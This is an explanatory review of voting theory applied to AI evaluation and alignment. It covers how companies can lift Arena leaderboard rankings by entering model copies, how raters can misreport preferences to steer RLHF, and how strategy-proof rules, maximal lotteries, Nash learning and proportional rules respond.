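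They then added ten copies of whichever existing model would most help a chosen target, and assumed each copy would repeat the original's results. Most targets rose by one to seven places, but one went from 19th to 4th. The best model to copy is one that loses to the target and beats the target's rivals. Ten copies among 55 models is a large addition, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to the effect of an ordinary new release.

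### Copies and luck

A company can also gain by entering copies of its own model, even if all users share the same preferences. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares each copy to an extra lottery ticket, because each receives its own random set of votes and the company can advertise the highest score. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10 per cent chance of coming first. If one company enters five copies instead of one, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or about 36 per cent.

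One paper estimated the effect on Arena by simulating new votes, using Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the true qualities. A single copy raised some models' best position by seven or more places. The gains were larger in categories such as coding, where each pair of models had 30 votes or fewer, and for models with many close competitors. Close competition is common. When the paper was written, the first-ranked model beat the twentieth only 58 per cent of the time.

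Hays and colleagues describe direct evidence from a 2025 test, in which Singh and colleagues (*The Leaderboard Illusion*) entered identical copies of a model on Arena and one copy ranked several places above the other. The confidence intervals that Arena publishes for the two scores overlapped, so a careful reader could have seen that the difference might be noise, but Arena did not allow ties in its ranking. Arena's operator has published a reply to Singh and colleagues' wider criticisms, and Fleisig and colleagues describe the extent of those problems as debated.

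Hays and colleagues propose a fix called *You-Rank-We-Rank*. Each company ranks its own models in advance, and a model's score cannot exceed the score of any model that its company ranked above it. If a company enters two copies of a model, the one it ranks first keeps its fitted score and the other gets the lower of the two fitted scores. The company's best score is always the first copy's, so the second copy does not give it another chance at a high score. They prove that the gain from copying becomes negligible with enough models and votes, and that the largest error in the scores never grows if companies rank their models correctly.

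Companies may not rank their own models accurately. Suppose a company's closed model is slightly better than its open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download. If the closed model got an unluckily low score, the correction would lower the open model's score too, and the open model might lose first place among open models. The company therefore has a reason to rank the open model higher. Correcting scores separately within each category removes this incentive. But the correction still uses a Bradley–Terry fit, so copies can affect other models' scores when users disagree, as in the Paris experiment.

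### Redundant prompts

A leaderboard score is an average over prompts as well as rivals, so duplicated prompts can change it too. Fleisig and colleagues added up to 10,000 votes, copied from existing ones, in the language where the target model did best. Some models rose by as much as 15 places without anyone having to vote dishonestly. Reka Core went from 33rd to 18th with extra prompts in Hungarian. Also adding copies of other models raised one model by 45 places. The number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard, so Arena's main text ranking, with more than 5 million votes, is harder to change.

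*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) simulates how such redundancy might shape the models themselves. In the simulation, each prompt tests a mixture of skills, and developers repeatedly add whichever new model would get the highest rating. Under Elo ratings, the models increasingly specialised in the skills that the initial prompts happened to test most. Adding new prompts chosen to separate the models made this worse.

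Their alternative treats evaluation as a game. One player chooses a prompt that separates two models, while two others choose the models that will compete. Ratings come from an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. A second copy of a prompt gives the first player no new option, so it need not affect the rating. But games can have several equilibria, and the usual way of selecting one favours spreading probability evenly across the options, which gives copied prompts more weight. With two distinct prompts and nine copies of the second, an even spread puts 90 per cent of the probability on the second. Liu and colleagues therefore designed a measure of spread that counts copies once. Under these ratings, the simulated models kept a broad range of skills.

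The case for a leaderboard ignoring repeated prompts is weaker than the case for ignoring repeated models. If half of all users ask about programming, that is a good reason for programming to count for half of the score. The number of near-identical models a company enters is not evidence of what users want. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping prompts and weighting the groups equally, but equal weights for English and Scots would also misrepresent most users. Weighting each group by an independent estimate of its share of real use would avoid both problems.

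### Other voting rules for leaderboards

Fleisig and colleagues also test a counting method that draws on the variant of Borda Nauru uses in its elections, in which a first place is worth 1 point, a second place ½, a third place ⅓ and so on. Low positions differ little in value, so adding several weak near-duplicates changes the result less. In the five-rater example, A beats B under this variant by 3.67 points to 3.5 even with the paraphrase. A second, still clumsier paraphrase produces a tie, and a third puts B ahead.

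Their version for leaderboards first ranks the models by head-to-head wins, then fits Bradley–Terry with each win by the model in place r weighted by 1/r. This reduced the largest gain produced by ten copies from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. The weighting therefore limits the extreme cases but doesn't make the ranking independent of clones.

A rule that satisfies independence of clones can still produce an unhelpful leaderboard, because the axiom protects only the choice of winner and near-identical models may fill the places just below it. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example with six models in which 40 per cent of users dislike all of the top three. Moving a model they prefer into the top three would help them and make little difference to the other users. The paper argues for rules that represent large groups of like-minded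 users, but notes that such rules are hard to adapt to leaderboards, where each user compares only a few pairs.

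## Can a rule be proof against raters who misreport?

A company that enters copies of its model can change a ranking without changing anyone's judgement. Raters can change a ranking more directly, by reporting preferences they don't hold. A rule is **strategy-proof** if no rater can get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever the other raters report.

### Burying a rival

When all five raters are honest, B beats A under the Borda rule, 7 points to 6. Suppose one of the three who want frankness reports A ≻ C ≻ B instead of A ≻ B ≻ C. This moves a point from B to C, so A and B tie at 6. If another of the three does the same, A wins 6 to 5. Voting theorists call this tactic *burying*.

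Misreporting also works on a trained model, because the unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit ranks outputs in the same order as Borda. With two false reports, A's reward exceeds B's by about 0.27. If β is 10, the trained policy gives A about 93 per cent of the time, instead of nearly always giving B.

The other two raters can retaliate. If all three A-supporters bury B, the two can report C ≻ B ≻ A, and C then beats A by 7 points to 6. The two prefer C to A, so they gain from this. But Borda has now selected C even though all five raters honestly prefer B to C, and it still satisfies PO on the rankings they reported.

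### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

With only two outputs, majority rule is strategy-proof, because a false report can only help the output the rater likes less. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that no acceptable rule achieves this with three or more. Suppose that:

- raters may report any ranking;
- the rule always selects exactly one winner and never uses chance;
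- at least three outputs can win, each on some profile.

Such a rule is strategy-proof only if it has a dictator, a rater whose favourite among the possible winners always wins.

The theorem is closely related to Arrow's. The A-supporters helped A against B by moving C, without changing their answer on A and B. This would not work under IIA, because C's position could not affect the order of A and B. But by Arrow's theorem, a rule that satisfies IIA and PO and always returns a ranking has a dictator.

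Strategy-proofness also leads to a dictator, because it forces a kind of IIA on the rule. Suppose a wins, and one rater then changes their ranking but keeps a above every output it was above before. Under a strategy-proof rule, a must still win. If b won instead, a must have been above b in the old ranking, since otherwise a rater who honestly held the old ranking would gain by reporting the new one. So a is also above b in the new ranking, and a rater who honestly held the new ranking would gain by reporting the old one.

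To rank any two outputs a and b collectively, we move both to the top of every rater's ranking without changing their order, then put a above b if a wins. Rearranging the outputs below these two cannot change the winner, so the collective ranking satisfies IIA. If every output can win, the collective ranking also satisfies PO and has no cycles. By Arrow's theorem, one rater is then a dictator, and the original rule always selects that rater's favourite.

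A rule can be strategy-proof if raters' preferences are limited in some way. If they are single-peaked, for example, choosing the median favourite is strategy-proof. In approval voting, raters mark any number of outputs as acceptable and the output with the most marks wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this is strategy-proof if each rater simply divides the outputs into liked and disliked, but not if their preferences are finer. For instance, if each of the five raters approves their top two, B wins with five approvals, but the three A-supporters could make A win by approving only A.

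### Can raters manipulate majority rules?

Copeland does better than Borda on the five raters' profile. A wins, and the two raters who dislike A cannot prevent this because they already rank it last. More generally, suppose a is the Condorcet winner and a rater prefers b. That rater already counts for b against a, so no false report can make b beat a. Under a Condorcet-consistent rule, a rater can therefore gain only if there is no Condorcet winner with their honest report or with their false one, which usually means there is a cycle.

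When majority preferences form a cycle, raters can manipulate every rule that satisfies PMC and selects one winner. Suppose three raters rank A ≻ B ≻ C, B ≻ C ≻ A and C ≻ A ≻ B, and the rule selects A. The second rater, who ranks A last, can report C ≻ B ≻ A. C then beats both other outputs by 2–1 and A beats B, so PMC requires the ranking C, A, B. The second rater gains because they prefer C to A. If the rule had selected B or C, the rater who ranks that output last could also gain by swapping their top two outputs.

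Copeland itself leaves the three outputs tied. If the developer breaks the tie at random, the second rater still gains if C is worth more to them than the average of the three. The argument also applies to Leximax Copeland subject to PO, provided the features allow all six rankings of the three outputs.

### Choosing a rater at random

In 1977 Gibbard extended the theorem to rules that use chance. Such a rule turns the rankings into a probability for each output, and is strategy-proof if misreporting never raises a rater's expected utility, for any utilities that fit their ranking. He proved that every such strategy-proof rule chooses at random among simpler rules, each of which either depends on a single rater's ranking or selects only from one fixed pair of outputs.

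If there are at least three outputs and the rule must never select a unanimously dominated one, the only rule proof against misreporting is **random dictatorship**, which picks a rater with fixed probabilities and returns that rater's favourite. With equal probabilities, the five raters get A 3/5 of the time and B 2/5. A rater's report affects the result only if the rule picks that rater, who then does best by reporting truthfully. The rule never returns C, and A's probability stays at 3/5 if C is deleted or paraphrases of B are added.

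However, random dictatorship ignores all information below first place. Suppose again that each rater scores the outputs at 10, 9 and 0, in order of preference. Always choosing B gives a total of 47, while random dictatorship gives 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 47 = 36.8 on average. An output that everyone considers a close second is never chosen. If one rater in a thousand has a dangerous favourite, the model gives it one time in a thousand unless the developer excludes it beforehand.

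### The cost of strategy-proofness in reward learning

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study how much social welfare a developer must give up to ensure that raters can't gain by misreporting. In their model, each of k raters has a linear reward with weights θᵢ on d known features, and answers n comparisons. An honest rater's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with those weights, while a strategic rater answers as if they had different weights. The developer knows who gave each answer and wants to maximise *social welfare*, the average of the raters' true rewards. A training method is strategy-proof if no rater can raise their expected reward by answering from false weights, whatever data the others supply.

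They show that two existing methods fail this test. The first, Pessimistic Social Welfare, maximises a cautious estimate of the average reward. Suppose two raters have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the outputs are a = (½, ½) and b = (¾, 0). If both report honestly, the total reward is 1 for a and 0.75 for b, so the method chooses a. If the first rater pretends to dislike the second feature and reports (1, −1), the totals become 0.5 and 0.75, so the method chooses b. The first rater's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second's falls from 0.5 to 0. A rater can gain from a similar false report under MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off rater.

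A single strategic rater can eliminate almost all of the raters' total reward. Suppose four raters each put a weight of 0.25 on the first feature, and a fifth puts a weight of 1 on the second. Output a is roughly (1, 0, 0) and output b is roughly (0, 0.01, 1). If everyone reports honestly, a wins with a total reward of about 1, but the fifth rater gets nothing. The fifth rater can instead report a weight of 1 on the third feature, which no rater values. If b's third feature is very slightly larger than a's first, b then wins and the total reward falls to 0.01. This works because one rater can claim a preference as strong as the other four's combined. Rescaling every rater's weights to length 1 would prevent it, but the false report in the two-rater example would still succeed.

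Kleine Buening and colleagues then prove that any strategy-proof method can fall to 1/k of the best possible welfare, even with unlimited data. They give each output its own feature, so that raters can hold any ranking. Each rater values their favourite at 1, their second choice at almost 1 and everything else at almost 0. A strategy-proof training method is then a strategy-proof voting rule, so it either has a dictator or can select only two outputs. If there is a dictator, everyone else may rank the dictator's favourite last and the dictator's second choice first. The method then obtains a total reward of about 1 when almost k was available. If only two outputs can win, everyone may rank both near the bottom, which makes the total almost zero.

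In their proof sketch, they attribute the division into dictators and fixed pairs to Gibbard and Satterthwaite. For methods that use chance, the relevant theorem is Gibbard's 1977 result, and the proof seems to have a gap in applying it. The theorem assumes that a rule uses only rankings and resists misreporting for all utilities that fit them. But a training method can also respond to the strength of preferences, and the proof establishes resistance only for the particular utilities it assigns. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that explicitly describing all strategy-proof rules for raters who maximise expected utility is a long-standing open problem. The 1/k limit therefore looks secure for methods that select one output, but less secure for methods that randomise.

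It is also a worst case. If each of our five raters values the three outputs at 2, 1 and 0 in their own order of preference, random dictatorship averages 1.28, which is 91 per cent of the 1.4 that B would give. With k raters and no negative rewards, random dictatorship always achieves at least 1/k of the optimum, because each rater has at least a 1/k chance of getting their favourite.

### The pessimistic median

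To do better than 1/k, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and accept approximate strategy-proofness. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has four steps:

1. Fit each rater's weights separately, using only that rater's comparisons.
2. Surround each estimate with a confidence set, a region that very probably contains the rater's reported weights.
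3. Take one weight vector from each set and compute the median of each feature's weights. Repeat for every possible choice, which gives a set of medians.
4. Score each policy by its lowest expected reward under any of these medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

A median resists exaggeration. Suppose five raters put weights of 3, 2, 1, −1 and −2 on frankness, so the median is 1 and the mean is 0.6. If the last rater reports −200, the mean falls to −39 but the median stays at 1. A rater can move the median only by reporting a weight on the other side of it, which moves it away from the weight they want. If the first rater reported −5 instead of 3, the median would fall to −1.

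This is enough only if the developer can adjust every feature independently. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the average features the policies can achieve fill a *hyperrectangle*, a box in d dimensions. The best policy then sets each feature to its maximum or minimum, depending on the sign of its median weight. With exact weights, this amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature, and raters do best by reporting honestly.

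Without the box assumption, raters can manipulate the median. Suppose the only options are a = (½, ½) and b = (¾, 0), and three raters have weights (1, 0.4), (0, 0.6) and (2, 1). The medians are 1 and 0.6, so the reward is 0.8 for a and 0.75 for b. The first rater prefers b, and can make it win by reporting (2, 0.4). This raises the first median to 2, and the rewards become 1.3 for a and 1.5 for b. The box assumption is strong because real outputs involve trade-offs of this kind. For example, an answer can't be both as brief and as detailed as possible.

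Even with the box, estimation errors leave some incentive to misreport. With probability at least 1 − δ, a rater's gain from misreporting is at most

c · κᵢ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where c is an unspecified constant and κᵢ is larger when the rater's comparisons reveal less about some of the possible policies. Four times as many comparisons roughly halve this limit. The loss of welfare compared with the best policy is at most

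c · √(d · log(k/δ) / k) + c · k · κ* · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The same limit applies if raters follow any strategy that is always at least as good for them as the alternatives. Such a strategy never reverses the sign of a weight, though it may exaggerate its size.

The second term grows with the number of raters. If we ignore constants and logarithms, keeping k · √(d/n) below 1 with 100 raters and 768 features requires more than 7 million comparisons per rater. The paper includes no experiments, so it doesn't show whether the method works with realistic amounts of data.

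The first term is also too optimistic. It is supposed to vanish as the number of raters grows, but the proof assumes that the median and the mean of the raters' weights converge to the same value, which is true of symmetrical distributions but not of skewed ones. Suppose there are three equally common types of rater, with weights (−3, 1, 1), (1, −3, 1) and (1, 1, −3), and that each feature can range from −1 to 1. The median weight on each feature is 1, so the method sets all three features to 1 and each rater gets −3 + 1 + 1 = −1. Setting them all to −1 would give each rater 1. The method therefore violates PO by choosing a policy that every rater considers worse than its opposite, and adding more raters or comparisons does not correct this.

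### Voting on each choice separately

Wojtowicz and colleagues set aside the problem of estimating preferences and ask which rules are strategy-proof when a deployed model repeatedly chooses between two outputs. If α is the difference between the outputs' features, a model with weights θ chooses the first with probability σ(α · θ). They define the model's *impact* as

ψ(θ) = E[α · (σ(α · θ) − ½)],

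the average change in features compared with tossing a coin. A rater with weights θₙ gains θₙ · ψ relative to the coin tosses, so the impact contains everything needed to work out how the model affects each rater.

Under their main theorem, the possible impacts for finitely many pairs of outputs fill a convex polytope, a many-sided solid without dents. Each impact inside it corresponds to exactly one model, apart from differences in weights that never affect a choice. A developer can therefore choose the impact first and then calculate the weights. For example, suppose the model only chooses between A and B, which differ by one unit of frankness. Following a randomly chosen rater each time has an impact of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. A single model with a weight of ln(3/2) ≈ 0.41 also chooses A 60 per cent of the time and has the same impact.

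They then prove that a rule is strategy-proof if it settles each pair of outputs by a separate vote in which extra support never hurts an output. Random dictatorship and majority voting on each pair are both such rules. Each vote has only two options and a rater's rewards add up across votes, so a rater does best by voting honestly in each one. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply, because it requires a rule that handles every possible ranking of the overall results. The majority's choices may form a cycle, but if all the pairs in a cycle are equally common, their feature differences cancel out and the effect is the same as deciding those pairs by coin toss.

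These rules always choose the best impact when all raters have identical preferences, but this guarantee is weaker than PO. If the three types of rater above vote on each feature separately, the majorities again choose the result that everyone likes less than its opposite. Random dictatorship also does badly in this case, giving each rater −⅓ on average.

The paper also shows that ordinary RLHF can be strategy-proof. If the training pairs match those in deployment and every rater simply reports which output they prefer, RLHF has the same impact as following a random rater on each pair. This appears to contradict the burying example, but the difference is in how the developer uses the reward. Suppose the model has to choose between two of A, B and C, with each pair equally common:

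| Fitted model's choice | Honest reports | Two raters bury B |
|---|---|---|
| **A over B** | 42% | 57% |
| **A over C** | 78% | 63% |
| **B over C** | 82% | 57% |

Burying B, by ranking it below C, raises A's chance of beating B but lowers A's chance of beating C by the same amount, and it makes C beat B more often. For an A-supporter who values A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, the average reward falls from 1.27 to 1.13. Burying helps such a rater only when policy training turns A's small lead in reward into near-certainty that the policy outputs A, as it does when β is large.

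Raters can also misreport by exaggerating their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this always benefits a rater whose honest answers are partly random, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. For example, someone who would honestly pick A 70 per cent of the time does better by picking it every time. This seems less harmful than burying, since the rater never claims to prefer an output they like less, but it reduces the influence of people who answer sincerely.

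They also show that random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare, which is worse than 1/k. Rewards in their model can be negative, so a weak preference held by most people can impose large losses on a few who feel strongly. This pattern did not arise in their four datasets (kidney allocation, food donations, the Moral Machine and language-model responses), where the loss was limited and was smaller where majorities were larger. In the language-model data, with 2,387 raters, some people still did worse than they would have under coin tosses.

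### Payments and weights

A developer can use payments to discourage misreporting instead of changing the voting rule. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) considers groups that report their reward models to a developer who maximises total welfare. Without payments, a group can usually gain by misreporting, for instance by understating how much it likes one response to make another more likely.

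The classic remedy is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each participant for the loss their report causes the others. In the two-rater example, the false report (1, −1) gains the first rater 0.25 but loses the second 0.5. The first rater would have to pay that 0.5, so they would do better to report honestly. VCG assumes that participants can express the value of a model's behaviour in money and that the developer can charge them. It might suit companies that jointly fund a model, but it hardly suits raters, whom the developer normally pays. It would also give richer groups more influence.

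*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also describes *peer prediction*, which bases a rater's pay on how their answers compare with other people's. The simplest version pays raters for agreeing. This encourages effort but can discourage dissent. If three of the four other raters prefer A to B, someone who prefers B would earn more by claiming to prefer A. More sophisticated versions, such as the Bayesian truth serum, reward answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. In every version, the payment must outweigh the rater's interest in how the model behaves.

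A third approach rewards accurate raters with more influence. In Hao and Duan's *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024), raters state the probability that one output will be preferred to another, and the system later observes which one was. Raters whose forecasts were closer get more weight in later rounds. If the penalty is the squared error, for example, someone who believes the probability is 60 per cent expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying so and 0.40 for claiming certainty. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) applies a similar scheme to crowd workers and proves that its total shortfall over T rounds grows only in proportion to √T.

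These schemes work when there is a later outcome to check against, such as which response users chose. They reward accurate forecasts, so they don't help a developer decide whose preference should count when people disagree. Kleine Buening and colleagues add that Hao and Duan assume raters care about their influence on the estimated reward, whereas real raters would care about what the model does. *Users as Annotators* (2025) also points out that most work of this type assumes contracted annotators. It proposes filtering and weighting feedback from ordinary users by its estimated quality.

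### Do real raters act strategically?

The theorems show that raters can have a reason to misreport, but not that any do. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that labellers might misreport to reinforce narratives they favour, but they don't present a documented case. A crowd worker who labels a tiny share of the data, can't see anyone else's answers and may never use the model has little to gain from ranking an output lower than they honestly would.

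Careless or unstable answers are better documented than deliberate misreporting. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two RLHF datasets and found that raters' inconsistency was systematic and biased in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. A strategy-proof rule doesn't correct such errors, because it only removes the reward for deliberate misreporting.

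Organised groups are a more plausible threat because their members can coordinate and care about the result, especially when a developer invites the public to shape a model's behaviour on political questions. Strategy-proofness prevents any single rater from gaining by misreporting, but a group may still gain by misreporting together. A weaker requirement, population-bounded manipulability, limits a group's influence according to its size (see the next section).

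## Do randomised and proportional rules escape the conflicts?

Random dictatorship gives raters no incentive to misreport their preferences, but it ignores everything they rank below first place. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so its developer can choose how often it gives each answer instead of choosing one winner. Besides random dictatorship, researchers have proposed two main kinds of rule for setting these frequencies. Maximal lotteries follow majorities as far as possible, and proportional rules give each group of raters a share of the answers.

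### A game on majority margins

A *lottery* is a probability distribution over outputs. One lottery beats another if, on average, more raters prefer an output drawn from the first to an output drawn from the second than the reverse. A **maximal lottery** is one that no other lottery beats. Kreweras proposed the rule in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in the 1980s.

A maximal lottery is an equilibrium strategy for a game between two players. Each player names an output without seeing the other's choice, and scores the majority margin of their output over their opponent's. If there is a Condorcet winner, both players should always name it, so the maximal lottery for the five raters gives A all the probability. In a cycle, a player who always names the same output will lose to an opponent who expects it, so each player has to randomise. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that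 at least one maximal lottery exists, and there is only one unless certain margins are tied.

Suppose four raters rank A ≻ B ≻ C, three rank B ≻ C ≻ A and two rank C ≻ A ≻ B. Then A beats B by a margin of 3, B beats C by 5 and C beats A by 1. The maximal lottery gives A a probability of 5/9, B 1/9 and C 3/9. To check this, we compute its average margin against each output:

| Opponent names | Margin of A (5/9) | Margin of B (1/9) | Margin of C (3/9) | Average |
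|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | −3 | +1 | 0 |
| **B** | +3 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| **C** | −1 | +5 | 0 | 0 |

No output beats the lottery, so no mixture of outputs does either.

In a three-way cycle, each output's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. C gets three times as much probability as B, even though seven of the nine raters prefer B to C. This happens because the rule is most likely to pick A, and C beats A whereas B loses to A.

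### Which axioms do maximal lotteries satisfy?

Maximal lotteries satisfy PO and give no probability to a unanimously dominated output. If every rater prefers a to b, then a beats b and does at least as well as b against every other output. Moving b's probability to a would therefore produce a lottery that beats the original.

Condorcet consistency holds too, and so does independence of clones. If C is a paraphrase of B in the five-rater example, A still gets all the probability. Separability holds in the sense that if two groups of raters have the same maximal lottery, it is also maximal for the combined group, because the combined margins are the sums of the two groups' margins.

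However, Halpern and colleagues point out that a near-copy can still change the result, no matter how close it is to the original. Suppose 50.1 per cent of raters prefer X to Y, so X gets all the probability. If the developer adds a slightly better version of Y that 50.1 per cent of raters prefer to both X and Y, the new version gets all the probability instead.

One example shows that monotonicity and strategy-proofness both fail. If two raters join the nine, one with the ranking A ≻ B ≻ C and the other with C ≻ B ≻ A, they cancel out and the lottery stays the same. If the second rater instead reports C ≻ A ≻ B, A moves up in that ranking, but its probability falls from 56 to 45 per cent. The change raises A's margin over B from 3 to 5, and C's probability depends on that margin, so it rises from 33 to 45 per cent. The rater gains from the false report because their true ranking puts C first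 and A last.

### Nash learning from human feedback

A developer can't list every possible output and solve the game directly. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, instead train a language model to play it. They replace the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes two outputs and predicts the probability P that a random person prefers the first. Training then looks for the policy π that does best against its toughest opponent π′:

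max over π, min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

The majority margin, as a share of raters, is 2P − 1, so this is the same game with rescaled scores. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that the solution is a maximal lottery. The proof also covers raters who are indifferent between two outputs, provided they choose at random.

Unlike a reward model, a preference model can represent a cycle. It also depends less on which outputs the developer sampled. With enough data on the five raters, it would learn the same shares however often C appeared in the comparisons.

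During training, the current policy produces one output and an opponent produces another, and the preference model's prediction serves as the reward. In the Nash-MD version, the opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the starting model. Munos and colleagues prove, for an idealised policy, that this version converges to the equilibrium of a game with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. They also tested their methods on text summarisation with another language model as the only judge, so the results can show whether summaries improve but not how the methods treat raters who disagree.

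*Jackpot!* tests disagreement directly. It uses an algorithm from *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), in which the policy competes with itself. At each step, the policy produces several outputs, and each one's reward is the average share of raters who prefer it to the others. This reward is a Borda score, but the outputs used for comparison change as the policy does. With the five raters and equal starting probabilities, B has the highest reward at first and C the lowest, so C becomes rarer. Once C makes up less than a fifth of the outputs, A's Borda score exceeds B's, and A eventually replaces the others.

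The experiment used Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and 2,048 simulated comparisons of three colours. The main population was the five-rater profile with colours replacing A, B and C. Self-play gave almost all the probability to the colour replacing A, while RLHF favoured the one replacing B. When the preferences of three equal groups formed a cycle, self-play produced each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on one arbitrarily.

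These results match the theory, but the test was easy. It had only three possible answers, and the developers made sure all three kept appearing during training. The self-play method also looked up the shares of raters in the data, so it did not need a learned preference model to generalise. It is still unknown whether Nash learning comes close to a maximal lottery over millions of possible texts.

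### Do lotteries escape Arrow's theorem?

*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) proves that Arrow's conditions become compatible if the options are lotteries and the collective preferences need not be transitive. Exactly one rule then satisfies PO and IIA and treats all raters equally. This rule ranks one lottery above another if the first has a positive expected majority margin over the second, so its top choice is a maximal lottery.

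Over single outputs, this rule is just majority rule, cycles included. In the nine-rater example, it still prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. An earlier section showed that keeping IIA and ruling out cycles gives some raters vetoes. Brandl and Brandt allow cycles, and rely on the fact that continuous and convex preferences always have a best option when mixtures are available. (Convexity means roughly that if someone prefers p to q, they also prefer any mixture of the two to q.)

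IIA also applies here only to the collective preference between lotteries over A and B, which must depend only on the raters' preferences between such lotteries. The probabilities in the maximal lottery can still depend on C. For the nine raters, the maximal lottery over all three outputs gives A five times as much probability as B, but removing C gives A all the probability. *Jackpot!* reports that its self-play method satisfied IIA, but it tested this on a profile with a Condorcet winner, where deleting any other output cannot change the result.

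The theorem also makes the strong assumption that, given two lotteries, each person prefers the one more likely to give them the better output when they draw once from each. Suppose a rater ranks A ≻ B ≻ D, where D is a dangerous answer. The rater must then prefer a model that gives A 51 per cent of the time and D 49 per cent to one that always gives B, however dangerous D is.

Such preferences can even form a cycle for one person. Let someone rank A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D, and compare three models:

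- The first always gives B.
- The second gives A 55 per cent of the time and D 45 per cent. It beats the first by 55 to 45.
- The third gives A 40 per cent of the time and C 60 per cent. It beats the second by 45 to 33, with ties otherwise, but loses to the first by 60 to 40.

Brandl and Brandt cite experimental support for preferences of this kind and argue that economists have demanded transitivity too readily. They also show that this assumption about preferences is essentially the only one that allows raters to hold any ranking of the outputs and still meets Arrow's conditions with equal treatment. If people instead maximise expected utility, the impossibility returns, and equal treatment is possible only when everyone divides the outputs into just two groups, good and bad. The resulting rule is approval voting.

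Expected utility seems the better assumption for AI outputs because people usually care how bad a bad answer is. The theorem is therefore a good reason to prefer maximal lotteries when a developer has only pairwise comparisons and has already excluded unacceptable outputs. It doesn't show that randomising removes the conflict for people who care about the size of the risk.

### When 51 per cent take everything

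Maximal lotteries randomise only when there is no Condorcet winner. If 51 per cent of raters prefer A to B and those are the only outputs, A gets all the probability. The earlier objection about permanent minorities therefore applies to Nash learning as much as to majority rule. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that the result is unstable. If 2 per cent of raters change their minds, the model switches entirely from A to B.

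Munos and colleagues had argued that Nash learning is less sensitive than RLHF to small changes in the population. In their example, three types of rater produce a cycle, and a small change in the size of one type shifts the equilibrium slightly but makes RLHF jump from one output to another. Both papers are right about their own examples, because the equilibrium changes smoothly within a cycle but jumps when one output replaces another as the Condorcet winner.

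In practice, Nash learning includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which smooths the jump. If raters split 60–40 in favour of A and the starting model gives both outputs equally often, the trained model gives A 73 per cent of the time with a penalty of strength 0.1, and 99 per cent of the time with a penalty of 0.02. These percentages depend on the penalty and the starting model, so they would match the raters' shares only by coincidence.

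### A rule that gives each group a share

Kim and colleagues group raters by their favourite output and propose two axioms:

- **Population-proportional alignment.** Each output's probability must be at least α times the share of raters who rank it first. The number α may depend on the profile, but must be above 0. At α = 1, the probabilities equal the shares.
- **Population-bounded manipulability.** If a group with share w misreports, its favourite's probability must not exceed γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. So a group can be certain of getting its favourite only if it includes everyone.

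Random dictatorship satisfies both axioms, but it requires raters' first choices, which vote shares from pairwise comparisons do not always reveal. Suppose three equal groups rank A ≻ B ≻ C, B ≻ A ≻ C and C ≻ A ≻ B. Two-thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer A to C, and two-thirds prefer B to C. The shares are the same if two-thirds of raters rank A ≻ B ≻ C and the rest rank C ≻ B ≻ A. Yet B is the first choice of a third of raters in the first case and of none in the second.

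Kim and colleagues therefore estimate an upper limit on the share of raters who rank each output first. Let u be an output's lowest share of the vote against any other output. Raters who rank the output first vote for it in every comparison, so their share cannot exceed u. The method gives each output a probability proportional to its u.

For the five raters, u is 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C, so the method gives A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent. For the nine raters, the probabilities are 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9, which are again the exact shares of first places. In the ambiguous example above, the u values are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, which add up to 4/3, so the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. In general, α is at least 1 divided by the sum of the u values, so it is at least 3/4 here, and a developer can calculate this guarantee from the data.

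The guarantee can be weak when there are many outputs. If every pair splits evenly, we can't tell from the data which output is popular, although half the raters may share the same favourite. Kim and colleagues prove that no method using only pairwise shares can guarantee an α above 2/m for m outputs, which is 2 per cent for a hundred outputs.

The method satisfies PO and monotonicity, and it limits manipulation much better than a maximal lottery does. Suppose 34.3 per cent of raters rank A first, 32.3 per cent B and 33.3 per cent C, and each group splits evenly over the order of the other two. A is the Condorcet winner, so the maximal lottery always selects it. But if all of C's supporters claim to prefer B to A, C's probability rises from 0 to 94 per cent. Under the proportional method, the same false report raises it from 33 to 37 per cent. The proven limit on the probability that a group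 with share w of the raters can secure this way is much looser, at (w + 1)/2, or about 67 per cent for C's supporters.

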